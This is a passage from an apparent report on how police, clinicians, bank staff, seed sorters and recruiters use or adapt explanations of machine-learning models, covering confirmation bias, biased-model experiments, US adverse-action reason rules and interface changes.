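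Eventually the officers stopped relying on the system. They used a simple Excel tool to analyse past crimes, and presented their own recommendations on a single slide without naming the source. The managers usually followed the advice and never noticed the change. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2021), the journal version of the study, compares the officers at this stage to kings, because they had gained influence by interpreting something that neither they nor anyone else understood.

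It is hard to say whether the officers' advice was worse than the system's. They had probably found a real fault in the system, which often predicted burglaries for the morning. They worked out that it seemed to time each burglary from the start of the period in which it could have happened, so if a family was out from 08:00 to 18:00, the burglary would count as an 08:00 crime. The station won a national award for cutting burglaries by 47 per cent in a year. Managers gave the system much of the credit, but Waardenburg notes that burglary may have fallen for other reasons.

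The managers thought they were acting on the model's predictions, so they could not have judged from the results whether the model worked. The police had kept data about individuals out of the system to prevent profiling, but the officers sometimes added the names of possible suspects, which an audit of the model alone would have missed.

### Confirming a view already held

Near the end of this process, one of the Dutch officers said that they would identify a problem themselves, then "double-check it with CAS" (the Crime Anticipation System) and find that it supported their judgement. If officers cite the system when it agrees with them and ignore it when it doesn't, their advice looks better supported but is the same as it would have been without the system. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out or give more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes.

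An explanation may do little to stop professionals from favoring recommendations that match their own judgment. Beer and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen in which police officers tended to accept recommendations that matched their intuition. When a recommendation didn't match, the officers were unlikely to change their minds, even with an explanation. Twelve of Rahman's 14 clinicians likewise said they would trust a tool more if it agreed with their own thinking.

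The effect of explanations may differ from person to person. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022) tested a tool that recommends whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. Twenty-three health professionals judged five invented cases with only the tool's score and recommendation, then five more with a SHAP chart and a plot of earlier patients. The researchers linked the explanations to confirmation bias and greater over-reliance in a sizeable group of participants. They also found that explanations could help when the professional was unsure and could reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Everyone saw the cases in the same order, so practice or differences between the cases may account for some of the change.

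Trusting a model more when its reasons match one's own can be reasonable. A doctor's knowledge is evidence, and the tools were designed for users to compare explanations with what they know. The practice becomes a problem if mismatches never lead to action, such as another test, a changed decision or a complaint to the developers. Someone investigating a workplace could ask for the last three cases in which an explanation surprised a specialist and check the files to see what happened next.

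Some specialists do look for a mismatch. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, studied 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians using a system that shows how a patient's risk has changed over time, the factors behind it and a written recommendation. Senior clinicians explored the data more actively and tried to find flaws in the AI's reasoning. Junior clinicians used the system mainly to organise their own analysis. The clinicians became more confident and found the work less demanding, but they were about as accurate as without the system. Higher confidence without higher accuracy would fit confirmation bias, although a study of 16 people could easily miss a small improvement. The study also tested the whole system, so it can't show what the explanations contributed.

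### Teaching newcomers and answering questions

The German analysts receive weekly burglary predictions from SKALA, a team at the State Office for Criminal Investigations in North Rhine-Westphalia. They evaluate the predictions and pass them on to operational units. SKALA provided no explanation tool, so the researchers adapted one of their own. An analyst could choose a neighbourhood on a map and pick from a set of questions, such as which attributes mattered most or what would have to be different for the prediction to change. The researchers first watched the analysts do their ordinary work, and a few weeks later each analyst tried the tool for about an hour.

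The analysts liked having the information but complained about the "scientific" language. They think about motorways, seasons and types of offence, while the tool described statistical summaries of past crimes. Some also struggled with the counterfactuals, even when the language was not the problem. Two analysts said they would use the tool selectively, to answer questions they received or to learn more about the model. The other two thought it would help newcomers. The tool's answers changed from week to week along with the predictions, which they considered an advantage over SKALA's list of frequently asked questions. Three of the four said they would still have to contact SKALA when they did not understand something.

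Using this tool for teaching is a problem because it explained a surrogate, a model trained to imitate SKALA's outputs, rather than SKALA's own model. The researchers had no access to that model, so they trained the surrogate on the ten most useful of 120 inputs. In some regions the surrogate found only 25 per cent of the risk areas, and about 63 per cent of its warnings were right. In others it found 51 per cent, but only 22 per cent of its warnings were right. A newcomer who learned from these explanations could form a false picture of the real system, and an analyst who used them to answer a colleague's question would pass it on.

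Beer and colleagues accept that their results depend on how well the surrogate matches the original model. They consider the surrogate good enough for studying how analysts react to such a tool, which seems fair. The complaint about language probably applies to the original model too, since both use the same kind of statistics, but the problem with counterfactuals may not apply to it.

Some clinicians also expect explanations to help junior staff. A senior nurse in Rahman's study said that staff still learning need explanations more than senior staff do, although only two of the 14 participants raised the point. Wysocki and colleagues similarly concluded that explanations helped less experienced professionals learn about the subject.

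But juniors are also the least able to tell when an explanation is misleading. A trainee who treats a SHAP chart as medical knowledge could conclude, as in the earlier diabetes example, that a large breakfast protects against the disease. A supervisor can guard against this by asking the trainee which of the listed factors are causes, which are only signs, and what the list leaves out. An analyst answering a colleague's question can use the same kind of scope statement as for any other explanation. An attribution can support the answer "The model gave this area a high score mainly because of recent burglaries nearby", but not "Burglars are targeting this area because it is easy to reach".

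### Do explanations protect against error?

The main argument for explanations in medicine is that they help specialists notice when a model is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, tested this with clinicians in 13 US states, including doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of nine patients and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to MDedge, a medical news outlet, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

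With a normal model and explanations, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than without AI. With a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm even though they showed the fault openly. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that relied on low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to these diagnoses.

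Doctors in a London simulation were much better at rejecting bad advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*) put 38 intensive-care physicians in a mock ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They first chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed doses that supposedly came from an AI, along with four kinds of explanation, including the five most important inputs and the predicted effect on mortality. For two of the six patients, the recommended doses were dangerously high or low.

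*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the physicians looked by counting fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians would stop the AI's treatment | 29% | 83% |
| Average fixations on the AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Average fixations on explanations | 75 | 94 |

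For 92 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, the physicians either stopped them or asked for a senior colleague's opinion. They looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but almost all of the extra attention went to the recommended doses. The small increase in attention to the explanations could be chance, but a study of 19 people was too small to rule out a real difference. The physicians did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often. They probably recognised the dangerous doses from their own training, which would have been easier because they had just chosen doses themselves.

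The physicians always saw explanations, so the simulation can't show how many unsafe recommendations they would have stopped without them. It was also easier than work on a ward, because the unsafe doses were extreme and the physicians were under no time pressure. The biased models in the US experiment suggested diagnoses that were presumably harder to reject at a glance. Explanations would be most valuable in such cases, but they did not help in that experiment.

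The physicians' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how they used them. On average, they rated the explanations' usefulness 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of the different kinds of explanation did not match how much they had looked at each kind.

Explanations are also unlikely to reveal an error caused by something missing from the model's inputs. Wysocki and colleagues planted one such error in each half of their test. The COVID-19 tool recommended sending home two patients who needed to stay because of complications related to their cancer treatment, which the tool was not built to assess. A SHAP chart shows only the contributions of the model's inputs, so a reader has to notice the omission without help. A short statement beside the chart, such as "this score does not include complications of chemotherapy", would be more useful here than a more precise attribution.

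Some results favour explanations. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit, but its test included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a test, anything that persuades people to accept more advice will raise their accuracy, including a convincing explanation with no connection to the model. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence from chest X-rays, suggesting that explanations may help more when readers can check them against the image.

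The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction, and to 88.5 per cent with the heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and it could also have come from seeing the same scans a third time.

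So an organisation should not count an explanation as a safeguard until it has tested that explanation with wrong advice. Like the planted-fault exercise for data scientists, the test needs both correct and faulty cases. The faulty cases should include plausible mistakes as well as extreme ones, and a comparison group should see the same advice without explanations.

### When it is reasonable to skip the explanation

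Specialists who ignore explanations may lose little if the explanations seldom help them catch errors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 physicians and seven nurses at a US hospital who had used TREWS, a sepsis warning system, in their work for at least six months. Its screen listed the measurements behind each warning and starred the most important ones. The system chose which to star by replacing each value with the population average and calculating how much the predicted risk changed.

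Clinicians didn't have time to explore the stars and other advanced features. They also didn't think understanding the system's reasoning in a particular case would change their decision. Some wrongly believed the system checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits, much as the Swiss claims staff mistook theirs for a keyword matcher. The clinicians trusted the system because of their experience with it, recommendations from colleagues and studies of its performance. Above all, they could check a warning by examining the patient. The developers had made this easier by delaying each warning until there was a sign of organ dysfunction that a clinician could verify.

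Clinicians have a good reason to skip the stars. Across five hospitals over two years, they confirmed sepsis in only 38 per cent of the warnings they evaluated, so a physician had to assess the patient whichever measurements had stars. If reading the explanation took 30 seconds and changed one decision in 200, clinicians would spend 100 minutes reading for each changed decision. That would be worthwhile if the change saved a life, but not if examining the patient would have led to the same decision anyway.

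The interviews can't show which of these is true, because the researchers did not compare clinicians who read the stars with those who didn't. The interviews also took place at one hospital, where staff had accepted the system unusually well. The argument holds only as long as people keep making the later check. Several clinicians worried about over-reliance, and one had already seen colleagues follow a tool's instructions and stop assessing patients.

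Police have no equally good way to check a prediction. When a patrol finds a quiet street, the officers can't tell whether they deterred a burglar or the prediction was wrong, even with an explanation of the prediction. To find out, the police would have to compare burglaries in similar high-risk areas with and without extra patrols.

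## How staff use explanations when they must justify a decision to others

Staff who must justify a model's decision that they can't change need a reason the listener will accept, which may not be the one behind the decision. A loan consultant whose bank has handed its decisions to a model, for example, can't change the outcome, but the customer still wants a reason. By contrast, a clinician who finds an explanation unhelpful can examine the patient and decide without it.

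### A bank, a seed company and a recruitment department

The most detailed evidence comes from Mayer and colleagues, who studied the German bank and two other workplaces. In all three, management had transferred decisions from experts to a model. The experts could not easily overrule the model, but they still had to present its decisions to their "clients", a term that includes colleagues as well as customers.

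| Setting | Employees | Fieldwork | Days observed | People interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans at a bank | About 135,000 | January 2019 to January 2025 | About 31 | 55 loan consultants, 15 customers |
| Seed sorting at a biotechnology company | About 3,000 | March 2021 to April 2023 | About 170 | 15 seed sorters, 8 supply chain managers |
| Recruitment at a consumer goods company | Over 200,000 | October 2018 to April 2022 | About 180 | 35 recruiters, 21 senior managers |

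(The article's text gives 46 interviews for recruitment, although the figures in its table add up to 56.)

Before 2017, the bank's consultants could approve a borderline application at a higher interest rate, and they explained refusals with facts that customers recognised, such as existing debts. After the change, they entered the customer's details and clicked a button. They hid the model's list of reasons from customers and gave their own, a practice that Mayer and colleagues call masking. One consultant found it convenient to blame new thresholds on inflation or the currency market, because customers would not know whether that was true.

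In one meeting, a consultant blamed the customer's credit history. The customer knew of no outstanding debts, but the consultant insisted that there must be a negative entry. The researchers don't report what the model's list contained, so the consultant may have been right. A customer can look up a real entry and perhaps correct it, but would search in vain for an invented one.

Masking can also hide faults in the model. If the model refuses someone with a high income and no debts, and the consultant smooths this over with a plausible reason, the developers may never hear about a possible error. Customers in the study seldom objected, because they tended to assume that the consultant knew best, though one talked of trying another bank. With so little criticism, the consultants largely carried on as before. By the researchers' last visit, in 2025, managers were worried that customers would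 see no value in a bank with branches and personal advisers.

At the seed company, sorters used to judge quality by looking at seeds and rubbing them in their hands. The company then brought in machines that combined x-ray, chlorophyll and light-based images and sorted each seed immediately, so the sorters had no chance to overrule them. The system also produced a graph and a report on the main features of each batch. At first, the sorters hid these. One recalled citing colour or size to the supply chain managers "even if that was not the reason from the model".

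The managers, however, had to decide which country each batch should go to, and they couldn't do that from "colour" alone, so they kept asking for more. The sorters began to study the machine's images and noticed features they had never used before. They explained these to the managers, at first when there were questions about a batch and later in weekly meetings. They went on to run small projects to see how the features related to results in the field. Mayer and colleagues call this enhancing, because the sorters were adding new expertise of their own to the output.

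Enhancing made the reasons more useful, but it's less clear whether it made them more faithful to the model. When a sorter points to part of an image and says that some seeds may come up late, field results can test that claim about the seeds, but they can't show whether the model rejected seeds because of that feature. For a manager deciding where to send the seeds, the claim about the seeds is probably what matters. Managers also used the sorters' explanations to answer complaints, and sometimes refused a refund on the grounds that the buyer had not looked after the seed. A good image may show that the seed was sound when it left the company, but it can't show what the buyer did with it.

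The recruiters began from a weaker position because senior managers often dismissed their judgement of candidates, and the recruiters' own appraisals depended on how many candidates passed the interview. When a model took over the screening in mid-2018, the recruiters welcomed it as a source of objective data and put its personality scores and word clouds into their presentations, which Mayer and colleagues call showcasing. The recruiters often didn't understand this material, and one said of a word cloud, "I have no clue why these traits were chosen."

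The managers were impressed at first, but soon wanted to know whether a score of 59 was good or bad. In late 2019 the recruiters began a four-month project with the developers to redesign the report, a practice the researchers call calibrating. They wrote a description for each score and added comparisons between candidates and high- and low-performing employees. The report also highlighted weak traits and suggested interview questions about them.

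The new report was probably easier to read correctly, because a score means little without a comparison. But the recruiters had chosen the comparison groups and written the descriptions, and they then presented the result as free of human judgement. Managers who didn't know about these choices could hardly question them. One manager doubted a candidate's motivation but was persuaded partly by her AI score, which was the highest. The same model had already selected her for the interview, so the score was hardly independent evidence.

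### What decides which practice staff adopt

Mayer and colleagues attribute the differences to two conditions. The first is whether clients believe the experts have knowledge that they themselves lack. Bank customers and supply chain managers believed this, so the consultants and sorters saw the model as a threat and hid its output. The senior managers did not believe it, so the recruiters had more to gain from showing the output. The second condition is whether experts meet the same clients often enough to learn what those clients need. The sorters and recruiters did, and both changed their approach. The consultants had fewer chances to learn this, because most bank customers apply for a loan only once or a few times over several years.

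| Practice | What staff do | Clients' view of their expertise | Contact with clients | Effect on the accuracy of the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Hide the output and give their own reason | Respected | Any at first; persists if rare | The reason may have no connection with the output. |
| Enhancing | Add their own knowledge to the output | Respected | Frequent | It may be right about the case, but its link to the model's decision needs a separate test. |
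| Showcasing | Display the output with little comment | Doubted | Any at first | It matches the output, but listeners can easily misread it. |
| Calibrating | Redesign the output for the listener | Doubted | Frequent | It is easier to read, but the choice of comparison and wording can slant it. |

Evidence from three workplaces isn't enough to establish that these two conditions are the cause. None of them had both one-off contact and experts whose judgment was doubted, and the bank differed in other ways too. Its clients were outsiders who couldn't complain at a team meeting, and its consultants had only a few bullet points to learn from, while the sorters could watch images all day. More contact with clients might have shown the consultants that their reasons were unconvincing without helping them find better ones.

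*Navigating explainability* (Mayer, van den Broek and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the research, sorted the practices differently, by whether professionals relied on their own expertise or on AI techniques and by how deeply they engaged with the tool. Depth of engagement is probably the better guide to accuracy, because people can't check a reason against an output they don't understand.

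### Bankers and drivers with little to pass on

Unlike the German consultants, who had a list of reasons and hid it, other staff get almost no reasons from their systems. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers about the AI systems they used, including five bankers and loan officers whose systems approved or refused loans. They describe such a worker as the "explainer-of-record", who answers to the customer for a decision the system made. One of the five said customers are "not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me".

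The system's output could be as short as "no" or "refer with caution". One loan officer had two clients who were friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and the officer could only say sorry. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that had followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They thought the system had missed this context, but they had few ways to add it.

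These workers wanted to know what had led to a refusal and what would change it. "Which levers do I need to pull?" one asked. A counterfactual can partly answer that question, unlike a list of attributions, and in a design exercise the finance workers included counterfactuals in explanations meant for customers. A banker who knows what would change a refusal could help a customer apply for a smaller loan, but could also present an unsuitable application in a way that gets it approved.

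The interviews record only what five people said they wanted. If a list of reasons made their own expertise look unnecessary, some of them might hide the list, as the German consultants did.

Improvised reasons can be true. In *Frontstage Mediation Work*, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 drivers for Shucle, a South Korean service that carries several passengers in one vehicle. An automated system chooses the route and the order of stops. Passengers complain to the driver about detours and give ratings that count towards the driver's evaluation. The drivers couldn't see the system's reasoning, so they pieced together explanations from what they knew.

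One driver told passengers that the route had changed because another passenger had joined, a reasonable inference since drivers can usually see when a new pickup appears. Another said that routes change because the service pools riders, which is true but doesn't explain a particular detour. A third said that the route was the most efficient one overall, which no driver could check from behind the wheel. Sohn and colleagues warn that drivers' accounts may differ from the system's logic, but they did not compare the two. The operator could compare them by asking drivers what they had said about a sample of detours and looking up what triggered each one.

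### How attributions become reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to state its specific reasons or tell the applicant of their right to ask for them. The regulation, as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*, requires the lender to give the principal reasons and does not allow it to say only that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score". Lenders therefore translate their scoring model's output into reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "length of credit history".

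Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, set out a method developed at the US bank Wells Fargo. With the final choice of wording added, it runs as follows:

1. The model estimates the applicant's risk of default, and the lender refuses the application if the risk is above a cutoff.
2. The lender chooses a reference, which is a profile that the model would accept.
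3. Software divides the difference between the two scores among the inputs.
4. The lender combines inputs that measure much the same thing, such as two counts of late payments, and calculates a joint share for each group.
5. The lender ranks the groups and keeps the largest few.
6. The lender matches each remaining group to a phrase that an applicant can understand.

The third step uses Baseline Shapley, a method related to SHAP that compares the applicant with one reference profile instead of an average over many cases. The formula is the one given earlier for SHAP, except that v(S) is the model's output for a single profile that combines the applicant's values for the inputs in S with the reference profile's values for the rest. The model's output is the logarithm of the odds of default.

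Nair and colleagues tried the method on simulated credit card data with a cutoff of 25 per cent. Their reference had a default risk of 1.6 per cent. The table shows how the method divided the gap for two refused applicants.

| Group of inputs | Applicant with a 29.4% risk | Applicant with an 85.8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Recent credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0% |
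| Late payments | 0% | 75.7% |
| Balances | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Use of available credit | 0.5% | −0.3% |

A notice to the 29.4 per cent applicant would give length of credit history and recent inquiries as reasons. The other applicant's results show why grouping matters. Before grouping, the four largest contributions were 31.3, 28.9, 26.5 and 16.6 per cent. The 26.5 per cent was for credit history, and the other three concerned late payments. A notice with these four reasons would have described one problem in three ways, without showing that late payments made up three quarters of the gap. Grouping loses detail but gives the applicant a more accurate idea of what counted most.

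Using this kind of ranking to judge whether a notice names the principal reasons still requires an assumption, because the arithmetic guarantees only that the shares add up to the gap between the applicant and the chosen reference. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs the method and examines what would justify this use.

### Where the comparison group enters

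The second step, choosing the reference, is therefore the most likely to change the notice. The calculation works with any of three references. Nair and colleagues say that lenders commonly use a profile with the best or nearly best values, and suggest that a typical value such as the median may be more reasonable. A third option, the nearest profile that the model would accept, would show applicants the smallest change they need, but it would differ from person to person and be hard to explain to customers.

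The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of Regulation B, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable comparisons, one with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark and one with all applicants. A lender may use another method if it gives substantially similar results. The Wells Fargo example uses a reference with a 1.6 per cent risk, far below the 25 per cent cutoff, so a lender that copied it would need to check that its reasons were still similar enough.

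Lenders that compare refused applicants only with people who narrowly passed can still reach different reasons for the same refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated a lender that refuses the riskiest 20 per cent of applicants. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant as measured by the model. Switching between these groups changed the main reason for refusal in 32 per cent of cases. Replacing the fitted model with the true risks changed it in only about 7 per cent, so the choice of comparison group mattered more than the model's errors in this simulation.

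Their most extreme case was an applicant who had recently fallen more than 90 days behind on one account and was using 53 per cent of their revolving credit, such as credit cards. The figures are in log-odds, and positive figures count against the applicant.

| | Against random people who just passed | Against similar people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
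| Length of credit history | +0.40 | 0.00 |

The random group used 53 per cent of their credit on average, the same as the applicant, so late payments stood out. Everyone in the similar group also had a late payment, but they used only 27 per cent of their credit, so revolving credit stood out. As with the insurance claim described earlier, the model and the case stayed the same. A lender could probably defend either reason, because both groups consisted of people who had just passed, but it would be much harder to defend choosing the comparison after seeing which reason sounded better.

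The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet in the comparison with the random group, length of credit history was the second-largest reason for refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately built a pattern into the data that made newer credit histories less risky for people who use a lot of their credit. Many lenders might be tempted to replace such a reason with a more sensible one. But the CFPB interpretation doesn't allow a lender to leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness may be unclear to the applicant, and it gives "age of automobile" as an example.

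The same interpretation lets the lender name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. A notice could say "length of credit history", which almost anyone would take to mean that the history was too short. If the history had actually counted against the applicant for being too long, the stated reason would be accurate but the applicant would misunderstand it.

### The US rules in late 2026

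The interpretation also requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. If a lender uses a model to refuse an application before any person assesses it, the reasons must come from the model. A loan officer's own view of the applicant can't replace them, however sensible. The lender also can't just pass on the factors behind a credit score it bought from a credit bureau as its reasons, although another law may require it to disclose those too.

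The CFPB also issued two circulars on the subject, which articles about AI in lending may still cite. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with decisions based on complex algorithms. Circular 2023-03 dealt with lenders that picked reasons from the checklist in the bureau's sample forms. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023), the bureau said that lenders could not rely on the checklist if its reasons did not accurately or specifically identify the real ones.

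The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on its website. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports that the bureau said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but both circulars were still on the list in June 2026.

The duty to give accurate reasons does not depend on the circulars, and it was still in the official interpretation on 24 August 2026. The bureau's amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July, but the changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern unintentional discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes. Under the Federal Reserve's version of the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduced as of the same August date, it is also not enough for lenders to tick a listed reason they did not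 use. A lender that invented reasons in late 2026 would therefore still be breaking the rule, even though both circulars had been withdrawn.

These rules govern the lender's statement of reasons, but even when the notice is correct, staff may give different reasons when the customer phones. Someone checking a lender's explanations needs to look at both the notice and what staff say on the phone.

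### Translation and substitution

Mayer and colleagues think it is mostly good to adapt explanations to the listener. They want managers to treat explanation as something staff and clients work out together, not as a fixed property of the software. Much of the evidence supports them. "Colour" didn't help anyone decide where to send seeds, a score of 59 meant nothing without a comparison, and grouping made the credit notice clearer. Every explanation for a layperson leaves something out, so a rule against changing the model's output would leave many people with reasons they can't use.

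A listener's acceptance of a reason is weak evidence that it is true. Supply chain managers were at first content with reasons the sorters had supplied themselves, and bank customers seldom challenged the consultants' reasons even when unconvinced. Senior managers found the redesigned recruitment report more convincing, but Mayer and colleagues do not report whether it led to better hires. Their study is about how experts keep their authority, which they can do with a false reason as long as nobody finds out. Someone given a false reason may spend months fixing the wrong problem, or give up a challenge that would have succeeded.

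The objection is stronger when nobody would discover a wrong reason. Supply chain managers hear from buyers if the seed grows badly, so a sorter who keeps giving poor reasons will probably lose the managers' trust. A refused borrower sees neither the model's output nor what would have happened to the loan. Adapting an explanation is therefore much riskier in lending, and an organisation can't rely on the customer to notice a wrong reason.

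The useful distinction is between translation, which puts the model's reason into different words, and substitution, which replaces it with another reason. An investigator can look for these signs:

| What to examine | Suggests translation | Suggests substitution |
|---|---|---|
| The stated reason beside the model's output | It names one of the largest factors in plainer words. | It names a factor that is missing from the output or contributed little. |
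| Two refusals with different outputs | The stated reasons differ as well. | The customers hear the same stock phrase. |
| Cases in which the output puzzled staff | Staff admit that it is unclear and query it. | Staff give a reason as confidently as ever. |
| Information that staff have added | They can say where it came from and keep it apart from the model's reason. | They present their own view as the model's. |
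| What happens when the listener follows up | They find the debt or late payment in question. | They find nothing, or fix the problem and get the same answer. |

Any one of these signs can mislead. A consultant may hide a cluttered page but still read out its main reason correctly, and a stock phrase about debts may be right if debts explain most refusals. Comparing the stated reason with the output gives the strongest evidence, but it requires a record of both. Asking customers straight after the meeting what reason they heard is probably more reliable than asking consultants, who may not want to admit making one up.

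A bank should break down the results by how clear the model's output was. Suppose it checks 100 refusals. The consultant found the model's reasons clear in 80 of them, and 72 of those customers heard a matching reason. The reasons puzzled the consultant in the other 20, and only five of those customers heard a matching one. The overall rate is 77 per cent, but the rate is only 25 per cent in the puzzling cases, where the model is most likely to have made a mistake. The bank should start with the 15 puzzling cases in which the reasons didn't match, find out whether the refusals were right, and tell those customers the real reason.

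## Changing the interface to fit the uses found

Once a use register shows what staff do with an explanation, someone has to decide what to change. The same panel can help one person and mislead another, so it makes sense to decide about each use separately instead of keeping or scrapping the whole panel.

### A decision for each entry in the register

For each entry, the person responsible for the screen can work through three questions:

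1. Does the explanation's scope support this use? Comparing the entry with the scope statement should show this.
2. What does an error cost? This depends on who would suffer from a wrong conclusion and whether anyone would notice in time to correct it.
3. Would another display serve better? The user's question may have a direct answer elsewhere, such as in the case file or a second run of the model.

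The answers lead to one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | When it fits | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The scope covers the use, and errors are cheap or easy to catch. | Make the use quicker. |
| Redirect | Another display answers the question better. | Link to that display at the point where people ask the question. |
| Warn | The use is worthwhile, but people may conclude too much. | State the limit beside the figure it concerns. |
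| Remove | The scope doesn't cover the use, errors are costly, and a warning would not make it safe. | Take the explanation off that role's screen. |

The Swiss modellers' use of SHAP to find interactions for a simpler model deserves support, provided they test that model. Other uses are harder to judge. For example, the intensive-care clinicians in Rahman's study wanted to use a list of contributing factors to decide what to examine first. This is within the tool's scope and a poor suggestion does little harm, but a clinician might check only the listed factors or treat one of them as the cause. The hospital should keep the list and add a warning that the factors are inputs to the model, not a diagnosis.

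A loan officer may want to use a list of attributions to tell a customer what would turn a refusal into an approval. This use is outside the list's scope, and a customer who relied on it could spend months paying off the wrong debt. Rerunning the model with changed inputs would answer the question, so the bank should direct the officer to a screen that does this. The officer should still tell the customer that the result holds only for the current model.

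Some of the German police analysts thought their trial tool would be good for teaching newcomers. But the tool explained a surrogate model instead of the real one, and newcomers have no way to notice the difference. Even with an accurate warning about this, they would learn little of value from the tool. The police should leave it out of training until it can explain the real model.

Designers should write down what they expect people to do differently when using a tool. Mansi and colleagues give the example of a risk score for child-welfare workers. The designers might expect the score to change which cases workers investigate, then learn from interviews that workers mainly want to consult a colleague about the score. The designers could then make consultation easier instead of concluding that the score had failed.

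### Stating the limit and supplying what is missing

Warnings are easy to add, so it matters whether they work. The best evidence comes from *Explanation Navigator*. Its study of Alex's credit score began with interviews of nine people with no training in machine learning. They saw a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one input changed and the rest stayed the same. The questions included which inputs mattered most, whether a given value had helped or hurt the score, and what would happen if that value rose.

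People usually understood what an explanation showed. When it didn't contain the answer to their question, they rarely noticed, and inferred one from an assumption about how the explanation worked. Four took the SHAP values as directions for changing the inputs. Seven assumed that the inputs in the smallest counterfactual change were the most important. All nine tried to judge importance from the curves, and one reasoned that on-time payments had "the steepest curve so it affected the current result the most". A steep curve shows that changing the input would change the score a lot, but not how much the input's current value contributed to the score.

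The researchers then put all three explanations on one dashboard. Together, the explanations contained every answer, but showing them all did not reliably correct people's mistakes. People tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive, and either took the others as confirmation or ignored them. One person had used the curves to rank the inputs, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the curves could show importance.

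An ordinary chatbot did little better. It answered each question with a suitable explanation but never told people why the first explanation couldn't answer it. One participant read the SHAP explanation and still believed the inputs in the counterfactual were the important ones.

The researchers therefore built a chatbot that first checks the user's question against a written record of what the explanation on screen can show. If that explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot says why, then shows one that can. The record covers each explanation method's purpose, how it works and what it can't establish. Ordinary software calculates the explanations, and the chatbot's language model only interprets the questions and words the replies.

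They tested it online with 316 people, each of whom saw either SHAP charts or the curves. One group got only a brief note on what the explanation communicates. A second group used a version of the chatbot that stated the limit and stopped there, and a third used the full version. The chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this.

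| Explanation | Brief note | Limit stated | Limit stated and missing explanation supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People given only a brief note, which is probably the most that many workplaces provide, were wrong most of the time. Stating the limit helped, and also supplying the missing explanation helped more. People with SHAP charts also got more of the answerable questions right with the full chatbot (80.4 per cent) than with the note (67.6 per cent), so people had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything.

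The chatbots' gain over the note may come partly from practice, since their users spent about 16 minutes on the study and the other groups about ten. Practice can't easily explain the difference between the two chatbots, because their users took almost equally long. No group in the larger test received the missing explanation without a statement of the limit, so the evidence that this approach fails comes only from the nine interviews.

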